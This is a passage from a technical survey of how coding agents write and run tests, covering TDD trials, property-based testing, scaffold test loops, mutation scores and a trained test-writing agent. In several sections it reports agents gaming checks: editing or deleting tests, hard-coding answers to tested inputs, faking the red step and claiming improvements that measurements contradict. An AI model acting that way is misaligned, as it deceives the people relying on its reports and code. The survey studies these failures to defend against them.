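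Agents in other conditions made a similar mistake with bit order. Zstd requires a program to read some bit sequences in the reverse of the order they were written, and agents often got this wrong. Some of them had tested it with a palindrome. The sequence `1001` is the same in both directions, so the test passes whether or not the code reverses it. A test with `1101`, which becomes `1011` when reversed, would have failed.

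The `average` example has the same weakness. `assert average([2, 4, 6]) == 4` would still pass if the function returned the median (the middle value) instead of the average. `assert average([1, 2, 6]) == 3` would catch that mistake, because the median is 2.

These weak tests contain correct expected values. They run the right lines, so coverage doesn't reveal the problem, and they would fail before the code exists, so checking for that failure doesn't reveal it either. Mutation testing could reveal it if one of the planted faults reversed the bit order.

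Yossi Kreinin, a programmer whom Luu quotes, suggests that someone who writes tests first knows less about which cases will be hard. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because agents that Luu told to use Verus, a tool for proving code correct, wrote the same kind of weak jump-table tests without being told to write tests first.

Luu's own skill, written in about two minutes, was meant to prevent such tests and got the highest score. It instructed the agent to think of likely mistakes in the riskiest parts before coding. For each mistake, the agent had to find a check where the mistaken and correct results would differ, preferably with asymmetric inputs. The skill also instructed the agent to use random inputs that reach interesting code, and to rederive important results in a fresh context, without seeing the code it had written.

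The agents didn't follow all of this. They almost never used a fresh context, and they still wrote palindromic tests. In one run, the agent identified bit order as risky, derived the result again and audited the code, but its test input was a palindrome and it missed the bug. The skill did get more agents to write meaningful randomized tests. Luu thinks it helped because it steered agents away from specific bad habits, while the three published skills in the trial read like tutorials. It may also have come first partly by luck, since the trial compared 30 conditions.

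The published skills were no better than giving no advice. Compared with naming the library alone, the skill for Hegel, a property-based testing library, raised costs by 26% at medium effort and 41% at very high effort, and didn't improve correctness. Another skill, from a collection with 250,000 stars on GitHub, told agents to use TDD. All 16 runs in which the agent never opened it, or opened it late, passed every hidden test. In the other runs, the earlier the agent read it, the worse it did. The agents chose when to read the skill, so this doesn't prove that the skill caused the failures. It does show that a skill's overall score can mislead if nobody checks whether the agents used it.

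### The repeat with GPT-6 Astra

Some of this changed with a stronger model. Luu reports in *Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra* that Astra passed all the hidden Zstd tests more than 99% of the time at medium effort, for about $1 per run. Astra also used the techniques better. Its fuzzing generated structured inputs that reached deep into the code and found real bugs, but the Zstd task had become too easy to show whether this improved the final program.

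Luu therefore tried two harder tasks. The first was IMAP, a protocol for reading email. Across 80 runs per condition, agents with no testing advice again did well, and the conditions that did somewhat better also cost more. The hardest task was to reimplement Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. No condition passed every test, even after an average of about 14 turns, so Luu compared the share of tests passed.

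On Pandoc, many techniques did better than giving no instruction, but TDD again did poorly. Agents using property-based testing libraries finally wrote actual property-based tests. Differential testing seemed to make agents examine the tests and the program's rules more closely. The whole experiment cost about $90,000, so each condition had only 25 runs.

The many wins over no instruction are also weaker evidence than they seem, because every technique was compared with the same 25 runs without an instruction. Luu considers it possible that those runs went badly by chance, which would make nearly every technique look good.

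Luu let the Pandoc agents see some tests and held others back. TDD agents did worse on the held-back tests than their scores on the visible ones would predict, which suggests they fitted their code too closely to the examples they had. Having many small tests doesn't seem to be the cause, since telling agents to use Rust's built-in test framework didn't have the same effect.

### Two smaller trials of TDD

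*TDD inside the agent loop* looked at the quality of the code as well as its correctness. Böckeler had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write small programs from scratch, with or without TDD instructions, and always asked for at least 80% coverage. Claude Opus 4.8 then ranked the programs without being told how Sonnet had written them. It usually ranked the ones written without TDD slightly higher.

These are the results for a medium-sized task, a program that turns raw records into a report:

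| Instruction | Tests written | Planted faults caught | Tokens, in millions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No TDD | 75 and 107 | 84.2% and 89.6% | 0.77 and 0.70 |
| TDD | 30 and 34 | 81.0% and 77.3% | 1.52 and 2.58 |
| TDD, with more emphasis on design | 51 and 43 | 90.2% and 81.1% | 3.45 and 1.42 |
| Tests first, without small steps | 62 and 90 | not measured | 0.27 and 0.62 |

The bottom row suggests that the small steps caused TDD's high token use, because the two runs that just wrote their tests first used fewer tokens than either run without TDD. Opus ranked the two tests-first runs second and fifth of six.

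This is weak evidence about quality. Böckeler compared three batches of TDD programs for the medium task with the same two non-TDD programs, so two lucky runs could have made TDD look worse three times. The logs are more informative. Agents sometimes skipped or faked the red step, or wrote so much code that the next test passed immediately. One TDD program added a headcount to a total in dollars, and one of its tests required the wrong total. In other runs, tests got the "expected" answer by running the code they were supposed to check.

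After reading the logs, Opus also suggested that the difference came from how the agents designed their programs. Agents without TDD instructions planned the whole design, including edge cases, before coding. TDD agents built the design one test at a time, seldom revised it, and never implemented behaviour they hadn't thought to test. Two of the TDD programs crashed on malformed input.

*TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) found that TDD instructions made a small Qwen model break more tests that had previously passed. On 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the share of these pass-to-pass tests that its patches broke rose from 6.08% to 9.94%, while the share of issues it resolved stayed at 31%. Adding a file that listed the existing tests related to each source file cut the share of broken tests to 1.82%, but the model then resolved 29% of the issues and submitted more empty patches.

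The harm from TDD in this trial came from a few patches. The paper lists five tasks with severe damage, which account for 687 of the 799 tests broken under TDD. Without those five tasks, the TDD patches broke 112 tests and the ordinary ones broke 156. The share of patches that broke at least one test was similar, at 33.3% with TDD and 30.2% without. So the trial doesn't show that TDD generally makes agents break more code, even for this model.

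The same caution applies to the list of related tests, since about a third of the patches still broke something. But telling an agent which tests to run takes little effort, and it addresses the problem that the agent doesn't know what its change might affect.

### When writing tests first has helped

The best evidence for writing tests first comes from *TDD-Agent* (August 2026), which tried the idea in two ways. The simpler one is a prompt for LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. The prompt tells the model to write three to five test cases, work out each expected answer step by step, and then write the program. The model never runs the tests, so they are only a way to reason about the problem.

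| Problems solved in one attempt | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 53.1% | 45.4% | 39.6% |
| Best of four other reasoning prompts | 68.5% | 67.5% | 43.0% |
| Test-first prompt | 70.0% | 67.9% | 44.9% |
| Test-first prompt with the tests removed | 68.4% | 67.3% | 43.8% |

The test-first prompt scored highest for all three models, but most of its advantage over the basic prompt remains when the tests are removed, because the prompt also asks the model to analyse the problem and plan a solution. The tests add between 0.6 and 1.7 percentage points, or one to four of the 224 problems.

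The full system works inside real projects. The agent writes tests for a missing function, writes the function and runs the tests, and can then revise both for up to ten rounds. On RepoEval, a benchmark of 455 missing functions from eight Python projects, it solved many more problems than simpler versions of the same system:

| Missing functions completed correctly | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
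|---|---|---|---|
| No tests, no revision | 68.4% | 73.6% | 53.0% |
| Tests first, no revision | 69.9% | 76.5% | 54.5% |
| No tests, code revised | 72.1% | 81.5% | 54.1% |
| Tests first, only code revised | 70.1% | 79.6% | 57.4% |
| Tests first, tests and code revised | 78.2% | 90.8% | 59.3% |

Writing tests first added only 1.5 to 2.9 points without revision. With GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek, freezing the tests was worse than rereading the code without any tests, probably because the agent couldn't correct a mistaken test. The big gains came when the agent could revise both the tests and the code.

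Writing the tests first may have little to do with those gains. An agent that wrote the function first, then the tests, and then revised both might do just as well, but the experiment didn't include that version. The method also isn't TDD as Beck defines it, because the agent writes a whole set of tests at the start.

The full system also beat mini-SWE-agent, which completed 61.3%, 84.2% and 53.0% of the functions with the three models. Some of that lead must come from other features of the system, because with GPT-5 mini even the version without tests beat mini-SWE-agent. In the full system, GPT-5 mini read about a third more tokens than it did in mini-SWE-agent, and DeepSeek read about 3% more.

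In most of the remaining failures, the function passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's. Some of the agent's tests were correct but too weak to catch the error, while others checked for the wrong result. Letting the agent revise its tests helps a lot, but the agent still accepts some incorrect functions.

### Why the trials disagree

The trials differ most in what they compared the test-first agent with. On LiveCodeBench, the alternative was a model that wrote no tests. Luu's and Böckeler's agents wrote plenty of tests without being told to use TDD, so the instruction could change only when they wrote tests and what kind. It's quite possible that writing some tests is better than writing none, and that telling an agent that already writes tests to use TDD doesn't help.

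The models also differed in how much they reasoned. GPT-5 mini ran at its minimal reasoning setting, so working through a few examples may prompt thinking it would otherwise skip. A model that already reasons at length before coding has less to gain from this.

Task size probably matters too. Five examples can cover most of the behaviour of one short function, but not of a compression format, where the agent has to guess in advance which of many features will go wrong. Böckeler's TDD agents did worse partly because they dealt with each requirement separately and lost sight of the whole design.

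A test loop also depends on the model interpreting failures correctly. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), which studied agents building web applications, found no consistent benefit from TDD when Qwen3.5 both wrote the application and judged the test results. Its wrong and repetitive verdicts led to unnecessary repairs, and it used up its attempts before it reached the real defects.

None of these trials measured agents that reliably followed strict TDD, so their results are better evidence about the instruction than about the method. They also didn't test reproducing a reported bug before fixing it, which is where the red step makes most sense. Alonso and colleagues did use bug reports, but with a small model running on consumer hardware. Researchers could run a larger trial with a current model, in which an agent writes the same test either before or after the fix, and compare the patches.

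### Property-based testing and fuzzing

Some techniques change what a test checks, which may matter more than when the agent writes it. A property-based test states a rule that should hold for every valid input, and a library then tries the rule on many generated inputs. With the Python library Hypothesis, a test of `average` might look like this:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

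@given(st.lists(st.integers(-1000, 1000), min_size=1))
def test_average_is_in_range(numbers):
    assert min(numbers) <= average(numbers) <= max(numbers)
```

Hypothesis generates 100 lists by default and, if one fails, looks for a smaller list that also fails. Nobody has to work out 100 expected values. But a function that returned the median would pass the test, because the median is also between the smallest and largest values. The test also misses the one input that crashed the original function, the empty list, because `min_size=1` excludes it.

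*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents write such tests. It had agents look for 365 bugs hidden in 40 Python libraries, using only the documentation as a guide to correct behaviour. One prompt was open-ended and asked for a test that fails. The other told agents to use Hypothesis and write at least five tests, each for a different documented rule.

| Bugs found | Open-ended prompt | Property-based prompt |
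|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.3% | 81.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 53.5% | 78.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.2% | 61.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.1% | 42.1% |

Opus 4.8 had the largest gain because it took the open-ended prompt literally. With that prompt, it found at least one bug in 97% of the problems but usually stopped there, finding every bug in only 12%. Opus did just as well (80.8%) with a shorter prompt that kept Hypothesis and the instruction to cover the whole specification but left out the advice on kinds of rules. Jing and colleagues think the gain probably came from the instruction to cover everything, though their experiment can't separate its effect from that of using Hypothesis. They also chose bugs that property-based tests can expose, so the gains may be smaller on ordinary bugs.

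The two prompts led to different mistakes. In a sample of failures under the open-ended prompt, 59% involved a wrong expected value. In 31% of the sampled failures under the property-based prompt, the agent had filtered out the inputs that trigger the bug, and in another 31% it had generated values from the wrong range. A reviewer of a property-based test should therefore look first at which inputs it leaves out.

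Agents have also found real bugs this way. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026) applied a tool called Agentic-PBT to ten widely used programs, including PyTorch, PostgreSQL and GCC. The tool prompts an agent to read the documentation and code, test only rules that the developers claim the program follows, and check whether each failure is a real bug or a bad test. They filed 180 bug reports. Other people had independently reported 44 of the bugs. Of the remaining 136, maintainers had confirmed 65 and rejected 3.

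Specialized fuzzers were still better at some things. On the compilers, one fuzzer found 23 crashes and Agentic-PBT found 4 different ones. But most of the bugs Agentic-PBT found were wrong results, which a fuzzer that looks only for crashes would miss. Naziri and colleagues suggest combining the two, with a mature fuzzer supplying the inputs and the model supplying rules from the documentation. Some companies already use models for fuzzing. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, whom Willison quoted in September 2026, mentions fuzzers powered by Claude that run every day.

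In both studies, agents looked for bugs in finished code that someone else had written. It is less certain that naming the technique improves an agent's own code, because the main evidence is Luu's Pandoc trial.

### What to write in a prompt

For a bug fix, it's reasonable to ask for the red step without asking for full TDD, since it takes only one extra test run. The request can also name the failure described in the bug report, such as the `ZeroDivisionError` from `average([])`, so that a test that fails for another reason doesn't count.

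For a larger feature, the trials give little reason to demand TDD. A better instruction would ask for a plan and for tests that can tell right from wrong, as Luu's skill does:

```
Before coding, list the parts most likely to contain subtle bugs. For each one,
describe a plausible mistake and choose a test input on which that mistake
would give a different result from correct code.
```

If the code has to handle many kinds of input, it makes sense to name a library and say how to use it:

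```
Use Hypothesis to test every rule in the documentation. Generate mostly valid
inputs, include the documented edge cases, and check the results as well as
looking for crashes. List any inputs you exclude and explain why.
```

Nobody has measured the effect of these exact words. Luu finds it more effective to look at what the agent did and then add a few sentences than to write everything in advance. These sentences can be specific, such as asking for four different streams instead of four identical ones. Looking at the agent's work also catches agents that ignore the request. Jamie Brandon, another programmer whom Luu consulted, asked agents for snapshot tests, which compare a program's output with a saved copy, but the agents wrote ordinary unit tests and called them snapshot tests.

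Böckeler no longer tells agents to write tests first and instead checks their tests with mutation testing, which works with any prompt or model. But instructions can go out of date quickly. Several that had worked fairly reliably for Luu with GPT-5.5 stopped working or became much less reliable with GPT-5.6, so a team that keeps testing advice in an instruction file should try removing that advice whenever the team changes models.

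## Making tests a required step of the workflow

An agent can ignore an instruction to test or follow it badly, so some scaffolds run the tests themselves. When the agent tries to finish, the scaffold runs the tests, returns any failures and has the agent keep working until the tests pass or its attempts run out. Someone still has to decide which tests the code must pass and what happens if it fails them.

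### Designing the loop

The most important choice is who supplies the tests. Böckeler's *TDD inside the agent loop* lists three arrangements: a person defines the tests and the agent writes the code, the agent writes a failing test and waits for a person to review it, or the agent does everything alone. The third is by far the most common and gives the least protection against a mistake shared by the code and the test. Reviewing a test takes much less time than writing one. For `average`, the reviewer reads `assert average([]) is None` and confirms that the user asked for `None`.

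People can also approve results without reading test code. Böckeler has tried a method called Approved Scenarios, which Ördög advocates. A small program built for the application displays each scenario in a readable form, and a person freezes the correct results. Any later change to a frozen result needs new approval.

The agent may need to correct its own tests, as *TDD-Agent* did, but it could also weaken them so that its code passes. A sensible compromise is to let the agent change the tests it wrote and protect those that a person supplied or approved. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* explains how to stop Claude's editing tools from changing named files, but warns that Claude can still change them with shell commands. Restoring the protected files just before the test run that decides whether the work passes is safer. The scaffold in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code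 Help?* (2026) does this, and also deletes any file the agent created where a grading test needs to go.

The scaffold can run the tests after every edit or only when the agent tries to finish. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents followed only 6.2% to 13.6% of their editing turns with a recognizable check before editing again or ending the run. Running tests after every edit would therefore give agents much more feedback, but half-finished code often fails tests just because it is unfinished. A project with slow tests could run a few fast ones after each edit and the full set at the end.

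The rule for passing should require more than a successful exit code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a test runner can report success after finding no tests. The agent's own opinion is an even worse criterion. The same work describes an experiment in which an agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, although 56% of the measured changes were zero or negative. A gate that relied on the agent's verdict accepted every cycle, and the final result was 19% worse than the best the agent had reached.

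Finally, the loop needs a limit on retries, because each retry gives the agent another chance to cheat as well as to fix the code. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in existing benchmarks to contradict the written request, so an agent can pass them only by violating the request. Across the models tested, allowing several submissions raised the success rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks from 33% to 38%.

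### One loop in pseudocode

This version assumes that a person has supplied or approved tests of the new behaviour:

The workflow first runs the existing tests on the starting code. If the run does not finish or finds no tests, the workflow stops and reports that the test setup is broken. It then runs the new tests on the same starting code. If any of them passes, the workflow stops and reports that the test does not detect the missing behaviour.

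repeat up to 4 times:
    let the agent work until it tries to finish
    if the agent reports that a test contradicts the request:
        stop and ask a person
    restore the protected test files
    result = run new and existing tests on a clean copy of the project

    if result did not finish, or ran fewer tests than expected:
        if the existing tests still run on the starting code:
            send the error to the agent
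        else:
            stop: "The test setup is broken"
    else if all new tests pass and no test that passed in baseline fails:
        accept the patch
    else:
        send the failing tests and their output to the agent

stop: "Not finished", and list the failing tests
```

Suppose the agent first makes `average([])` return 0. The new test fails, the scaffold sends back the message that 0 is not `None`, and the agent gets another attempt. If the agent instead leaves a syntax error that prevents the tests from loading, the starting code still runs, so the scaffold sends the error back to the agent. If the test database is down, the starting code fails too, and the loop stops because no edit to `average` would help.

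If the loop counts an unfinished test run as a failed test, the agent would keep trying to repair code that may be correct, but counting the run as a pass would mean accepting untested code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends recording a timeout separately from a failed assertion.

Claude Code users can build a simpler version with a hook, which is a command or prompt that runs automatically at a set point. A Stop hook runs when Claude finishes responding, and its script can be very short:

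```bash
#!/bin/bash
pytest -q >&2 || exit 2
```

The script uses `exit 2` because, by default, Claude Code makes Claude keep working when the hook exits with code 2. It treats most other error codes as a fault in the hook and lets Claude stop. Pytest exits with 1 when a test fails, so a hook that only ran `pytest` would let Claude finish with failing tests. The hook also runs after Claude answers a simple question, so a fuller script would first check whether any code had changed.

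The script should count its own retries too. Claude Code overrides a Stop hook after eight blocks in a row, but only if Claude used no tools in between. Anthropic suggests checking a field that shows whether the hook has already made Claude continue, and allowing the stop if so. That prevents an endless loop, but it also lets Claude finish on the second attempt with tests still failing. *Mixture of Self-Improving Branches For Agent Harness Optimization* (2026) describes a scaffold with the same weakness. The scaffold asks for verification the first time the agent tries to finish and accepts the next attempt unconditionally.

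### TDFlow and the value of human-written tests

Han, Maddikayala and colleagues (2025), in *TDFlow*, took the decision to test away from the model entirely. Their scaffold runs the tests in a fixed cycle and divides the other work among four sub-agents, each a model with its own prompt and tools:

| Sub-agent | What it sees | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Generate Tests (optional) | The issue, the project and an existing test as an example | Write new tests and run them |
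| Explore Files | The issue, the project, the failing tests, all earlier patches and reports on why they failed | Propose a patch, without editing files or running commands |
| Revise Patch | A patch that doesn't fit the files it is meant to change, and the project | Correct the patch's surrounding lines, but not the new code |
| Debug One | The issue, the latest patch, the project and one failing test with its output | Step through the code in a debugger and write a report |

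After each patch, the scaffold runs all the tests and starts a separate Debug One sub-agent for each failure, up to 18 per round. Explore Files receives their reports and writes a new patch against the original code, so bad edits don't carry over. If no patch fully succeeds within ten rounds, the scaffold picks the one that passes the most new tests without breaking existing ones. No sub-agent can change the tests once the repair begins.

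Han and colleagues ran the system on SWE-bench Verified, once with the benchmark's hidden tests and once with tests it wrote itself:

| Source of the tests | Issues resolved | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 94.3% | $1.01 |
| Human-written, without Debug One | 87.2% | $0.73 |
| Generate Tests sub-agent | 68.0% | $4.12 |

The 94.3% isn't comparable with ordinary scores on this benchmark, because the system could see the tests used to grade it. It also excludes 45 tasks that the system couldn't run. The figure matches 429 successes in the remaining 455 tasks, and counting those 45 as failures would lower it to 85.8%, still about 18 percentage points above the 68.0%. The 68.0% doesn't match any whole number of successes out of 455, so the two runs may have covered different sets of tasks.

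The system was much better at writing code to pass a correct test than at working out what the test should check. On tasks where every generated test was valid, meaning it failed before the human fix and passed after it, the system resolved 93.3% of the issues, almost the same rate as with human-written tests. Han and colleagues conclude that writing valid tests is the main remaining obstacle.

That conclusion is probably right for this system, but writing tests is less difficult than the gap suggests. Tasks where the model wrote only valid tests were probably clearer or easier than the rest. Human tests can also reveal details missing from the issue, as OpenAI found when it audited the benchmark. An older model, Claude 4 Sonnet, wrote the tests, while GPT-5 did the other work. TDFlow also had no way to correct a bad test, which Han and colleagues consider the main reason it did worse than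 other leading systems when it wrote its own tests.

Supplying the tests doesn't guarantee success either. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks, Han and colleagues gave the human-written tests to several systems running GPT-4.1. TDFlow resolved 88.8% of the issues it attempted, compared with 61.0% for Agentless and 49.0% for SWE-agent. How a scaffold uses test failures evidently matters a lot. Still, a team with little time per task should probably spend it stating or checking the expected results, since a person adds the most there.

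### Measured effects of completion checks

Many completion checks only ask the agent to look again. Zhang and colleagues compared such checks on seven models, with about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks and three runs per task. Without any check, the models averaged 55.1% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and 70.9% on the SWE-bench Verified tasks. These are the average changes:

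| When the agent tried to finish | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Asked it to inspect its changes | +0.7 points | +0.5 |
| Asked it to run the work and check it | +2.6 | −0.5 |
| Rejected the work and told it to continue | +4.0 | +5.3 |
| Rejected it earlier, in a message from the user | +6.0 | +6.2 |

Rejection helped most, but it raised costs by about 50% to 75%. It also gave the agent no evidence of a fault, so an agent with correct work had to look for something to change, and some did damage in the process. When asked to recheck its work on one task, Kimi K2.7 Code committed test content to the branches it was supposed to deploy and left it there. It failed that task, which it had passed without the check.

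Zhang and colleagues recommend having a separate model inspect the work and run its own checks, rather than asking the agent to recheck itself, because the separate model was better value. It raised success by 5.9 to 9.5 points on Terminal-Bench and 3.9 to 6.6 on SWE-bench Verified, while total costs rose by at most 25%. It could also give the agent a specific failing case, such as a date placed before an address when the agent's code was written for the opposite order.

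The most careful test of checks run by the scaffold itself used a very small model. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a scaffold for models that fit on a laptop. The scaffold stops the agent from finishing if, for example, the agent has done no work, a promised file is missing or the project's tests fail. On 18 tasks with three runs each, a two-billion-parameter model scored 0.861 out of 1 with all six checks on, 0.755 with four off and 0.710 with five off. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the highest and lowest scores is 0.064 to 0.246, so the benefit is unlikely to be chance.

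These results can't show how much of the benefit came from running tests, because the scaffold switched several checks off together and ran tests only where a test file existed. A larger model may also need fewer reminders to create a file. In a separate comparison of four scaffolds, the checks blocked at least one attempt to finish in 40 of Mingbird's 72 runs. Half of those runs then produced every required file.

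Wang and Huang also put the same idea in the prompt, telling the model to verify every required file before finishing. With this instruction, three other scaffolds still scored lower than Mingbird, whose own score fell slightly, from 0.845 to 0.801. They didn't test the instruction in Mingbird with its checks switched off, which would have made the comparison cleaner.

There is less evidence for stronger models. *Self-Harness* (2026), which studies scaffolds that revise themselves, gives one example with GLM-5 and the astronomy library Astropy. Under the original scaffold, the agent checked only the syntax of its patch, which failed all four fail-to-pass tests and five pass-to-pass tests. The revised scaffold had the agent repair missing packages and run the tests before submitting, and its patch passed all 72 tests. This shows how requiring a test run can help, but not how often it does,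 because it is a single chosen example.

### Deleted tests and code that fits only the tests

In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, despite strict instructions not to. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests. These tasks can't be passed honestly, so the rate on normal work should be far lower. Three engineers inspected TDFlow's 800 runs with human-written tests and found seven cases of cheating. TDFlow blocked changes to test folders, which may have reduced cheating.

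Making the tests read-only, or restoring them before the deciding run, prevents this kind of cheating. It doesn't stop an agent from writing code that works only on the tests:

```python
def average(numbers):
    if numbers == [2, 4, 6]:
        return 4
    return None
```

This passes both `test_empty_list` and `test_three_numbers`. Some models in *ImpossibleBench* did the same thing less obviously, by returning an object that compared equal to any value or by counting calls and changing the answer based on the count.

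Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost zero but also lowered success on the original tasks. A team can get much of the benefit of both hidden and visible tests by showing the agent some tests and keeping others for a final run. The agent shouldn't see the results of that run and then try again, or it could gradually fit its code to the held-back tests too. Tests with random inputs also make memorized answers less useful.

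Letting an agent stop and flag a faulty task for a person can also reduce cheating. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents this option, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. These models all date from 2025, so a team should test the option with its current model before relying on it.

### Flaky tests

A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others with the same code. Even rare failures add up. If a project has 50 such tests and each fails independently 2% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is:

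1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

A loop that requires every test to pass would therefore reject correct code almost two-thirds of the time, and the agent might then make unnecessary changes to it.

Running the existing tests several times on the starting code identifies many of the flaky ones. The scaffold can then rerun those tests when they fail, while a failure in any other test still blocks completion. Retrying every failed test could hide new bugs. If a bug makes a test fail half the time, accepting any pass in three tries would miss it 87.5% of the time. Someone still needs to fix the flaky tests eventually, because they provide weaker protection until then.

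### Coverage targets and mutation scores

Agents can meet a coverage target with tests that check nothing. This one runs every line of the corrected `average`:

```python
def test_average_runs():
    average([])
    average([2, 4, 6])
```

Mutation testing exposes the weakness:

| Planted fault | `test_average_runs` | `test_empty_list` and `test_three_numbers` |
|---|---|---|
| `return None` becomes `return 0` | misses | catch |
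| `if not numbers` becomes `if numbers` | catches, because the code crashes | catch |
| `/` becomes `*` | misses | catch |
| **Mutation score** | **1 of 3** | **3 of 3** |

The tests for Böckeler's first four medium-sized programs likewise reached 99% or 100% coverage but still missed many planted faults.

A scaffold can require a minimum mutation score before the agent can finish, and send it any planted faults its tests missed. The threshold shouldn't be 100%, because some planted faults don't change what the program does, so no test can catch them. Even 80% may be too strict for some projects, since the human-written tests in Pasternak and colleagues' study scored well below that. A team could measure its existing tests first and require new ones to score at least as high.

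Mutation testing is slow because the tests have to run again for each fault. With 40 faults and a 30-second test run, it takes 20 minutes. Planting faults only in the changed lines, after the ordinary tests pass, keeps this manageable.

The score measures how well tests detect changes to the current code, not whether that code is correct. An agent could raise the score by copying expected values from the program's output, so a person should still check the most important expected values.

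## Training a separate test writer

A scaffold can force an agent to run tests, but it can't ensure that the tests are correct. An agent that writes both the patch and the test in one run can misread the issue and repeat the mistake in both, so the test passes even though the bug remains. In *ExecCritic*, Tao and colleagues gave the two jobs to separate agents and trained one only to write tests. Tests from the trained agent raised the share of issues resolved, while tests from the same model before training lowered it.

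### One misreading in both the patch and the test

In the Django case described earlier, a separate test agent caught a case that the first patch had missed, an empty list. The patch checked the type of an optional argument, `real_apps`, only if Python treated its value as true. Python treats an empty list as false, so the patch skipped the check, just as it did when the argument was missing.

An agent with that blind spot would probably overlook the empty list in its own test too. It might test a non-empty list, see the test fail on the old code and pass on the new, and submit.

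*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measures how much faulty code distorts the tests written after it. Five fairly small models wrote ten solutions to each problem in three sets of Python exercises. For each problem, the researchers kept the wrong solution that was hardest to catch, then had the models write tests. Tests written after the faulty code caught 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't remove the difference.

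Even the tests written first missed three quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers chose faults that few of the reference tests exposed, and partly because it is hard to write tests without seeing the code. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote sets of tests from a specification alone. The correct human-written program passed only 30% to 56% of these sets, depending on the model.

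Using two agents doesn't guarantee independent mistakes either. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues that a second agent helps only if it doesn't pick up the first agent's interpretation, for example by reading its code or explanation. Two agents that run on the same model may also share blind spots from training. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their agents can misread an issue in the same way, even though they have separate contexts and can change different files.

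### How ExecCritic divides the work

The system handles each issue in five steps:

1. The test agent reads the issue and the original code. It submits a test, the exact command to run it, and a short description of the behaviour it checks, including other readings of the issue that it rejected.
2. The scaffold runs the test on the original code, where it must fail. If the test passes or can't run, the agent can try again, up to five submissions in total.
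3. The repair agent writes a first patch without any feedback from the test.
4. The scaffold runs the test on the patch and submits the patch immediately if it passes. If it fails, the repair agent sees the output but not the test's code, and can revise the patch up to five times. Nobody can change the test during this step.
5. The benchmark's hidden tests grade the submitted patch.

If the test agent never produces a test that fails on the original code, the scaffold submits the first patch unchanged. The repair agent can submit a patch that fails the test if it judges the test to be wrong. After five unsuccessful revisions, the scaffold submits the latest patch.

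Test output alone can redirect a repair. In Sphinx, a program that builds documentation, one bug split the type `dict(str, str)` at its comma. The repair agent first edited the wrong parser. The test output then showed `str) name (dict(str,)` where the page should have displayed `name (dict(str, str))`. The agent traced this text to the right parser, and its second revision passed both the agent-written test and the hidden tests. However, it left the unnecessary first edit in the patch, and neither set of tests detected it.

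### How training scores a test

Failing on the original code is a weak requirement, since even the mistaken `assert average([]) == 0` meets it. During training, the scaffold therefore also runs each test on the human fix and on up to eight other patches that the hidden tests have already labelled correct or wrong. The test agent never sees these results. They only determine its reward:

| Result | Reward |
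|---|---|
| No valid submission | −0.2 |
| The test passes on the original code or fails on the human fix | 0 |
| It fails on the original and passes on the fix, with balanced accuracy below 0.8 | 0.2 |
| The same, with balanced accuracy from 0.8 to just under 1 | 0.5 |
| The same, with balanced accuracy of 1 | 1.0 |

Balanced accuracy measures how well the test separates the other patches:

balanced accuracy = (share of correct patches that pass + share of wrong patches that fail) / 2

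Suppose a test fails on the original code and passes on the human fix. The scaffold then tries it on four correct patches and four wrong ones. All four correct patches pass, and three of the four wrong ones fail:

(4/4 + 3/4) / 2 = 0.875

The reward is 0.5. Catching the last wrong patch would raise it to 1.0, while rejecting one of the correct patches would lower balanced accuracy to 0.75 and the reward to 0.2.

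Averaging the two shares matters when most patches are of one kind. If seven patches are correct and one is wrong, a test that passes all eight gives the right verdict on 87.5% of them, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%.

A run loses half its reward if it takes more than eight turns longer than the shortest run at the same reward level. This discourages the agent from exploring the project indefinitely. It can't teach the agent to skip testing, as a general penalty on long coding runs could, because a run without a test never earns a positive reward.

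Reinforcement learning didn't work on the untrained model, Qwen3.5-35B. The model rarely wrote a usable test, so most attempts at an issue probably got the same reward and GRPO had few differences to learn from. Before reinforcement learning, Tao and colleagues trained the model to imitate 5,000 logs from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Doubling the number of logs didn't improve the model further, but 200 steps of reinforcement learning did.

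After reinforcement learning, 62.2% of the model's tests were valid when it had first imitated logs from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared with 36.2% when it had imitated logs from GPT-5.6 Sol, which is better at writing tests. The DeepSeek logs included DeepSeek's reasoning and the GPT logs had no reasoning, which may explain the gap, but the two sets also differed in other ways.

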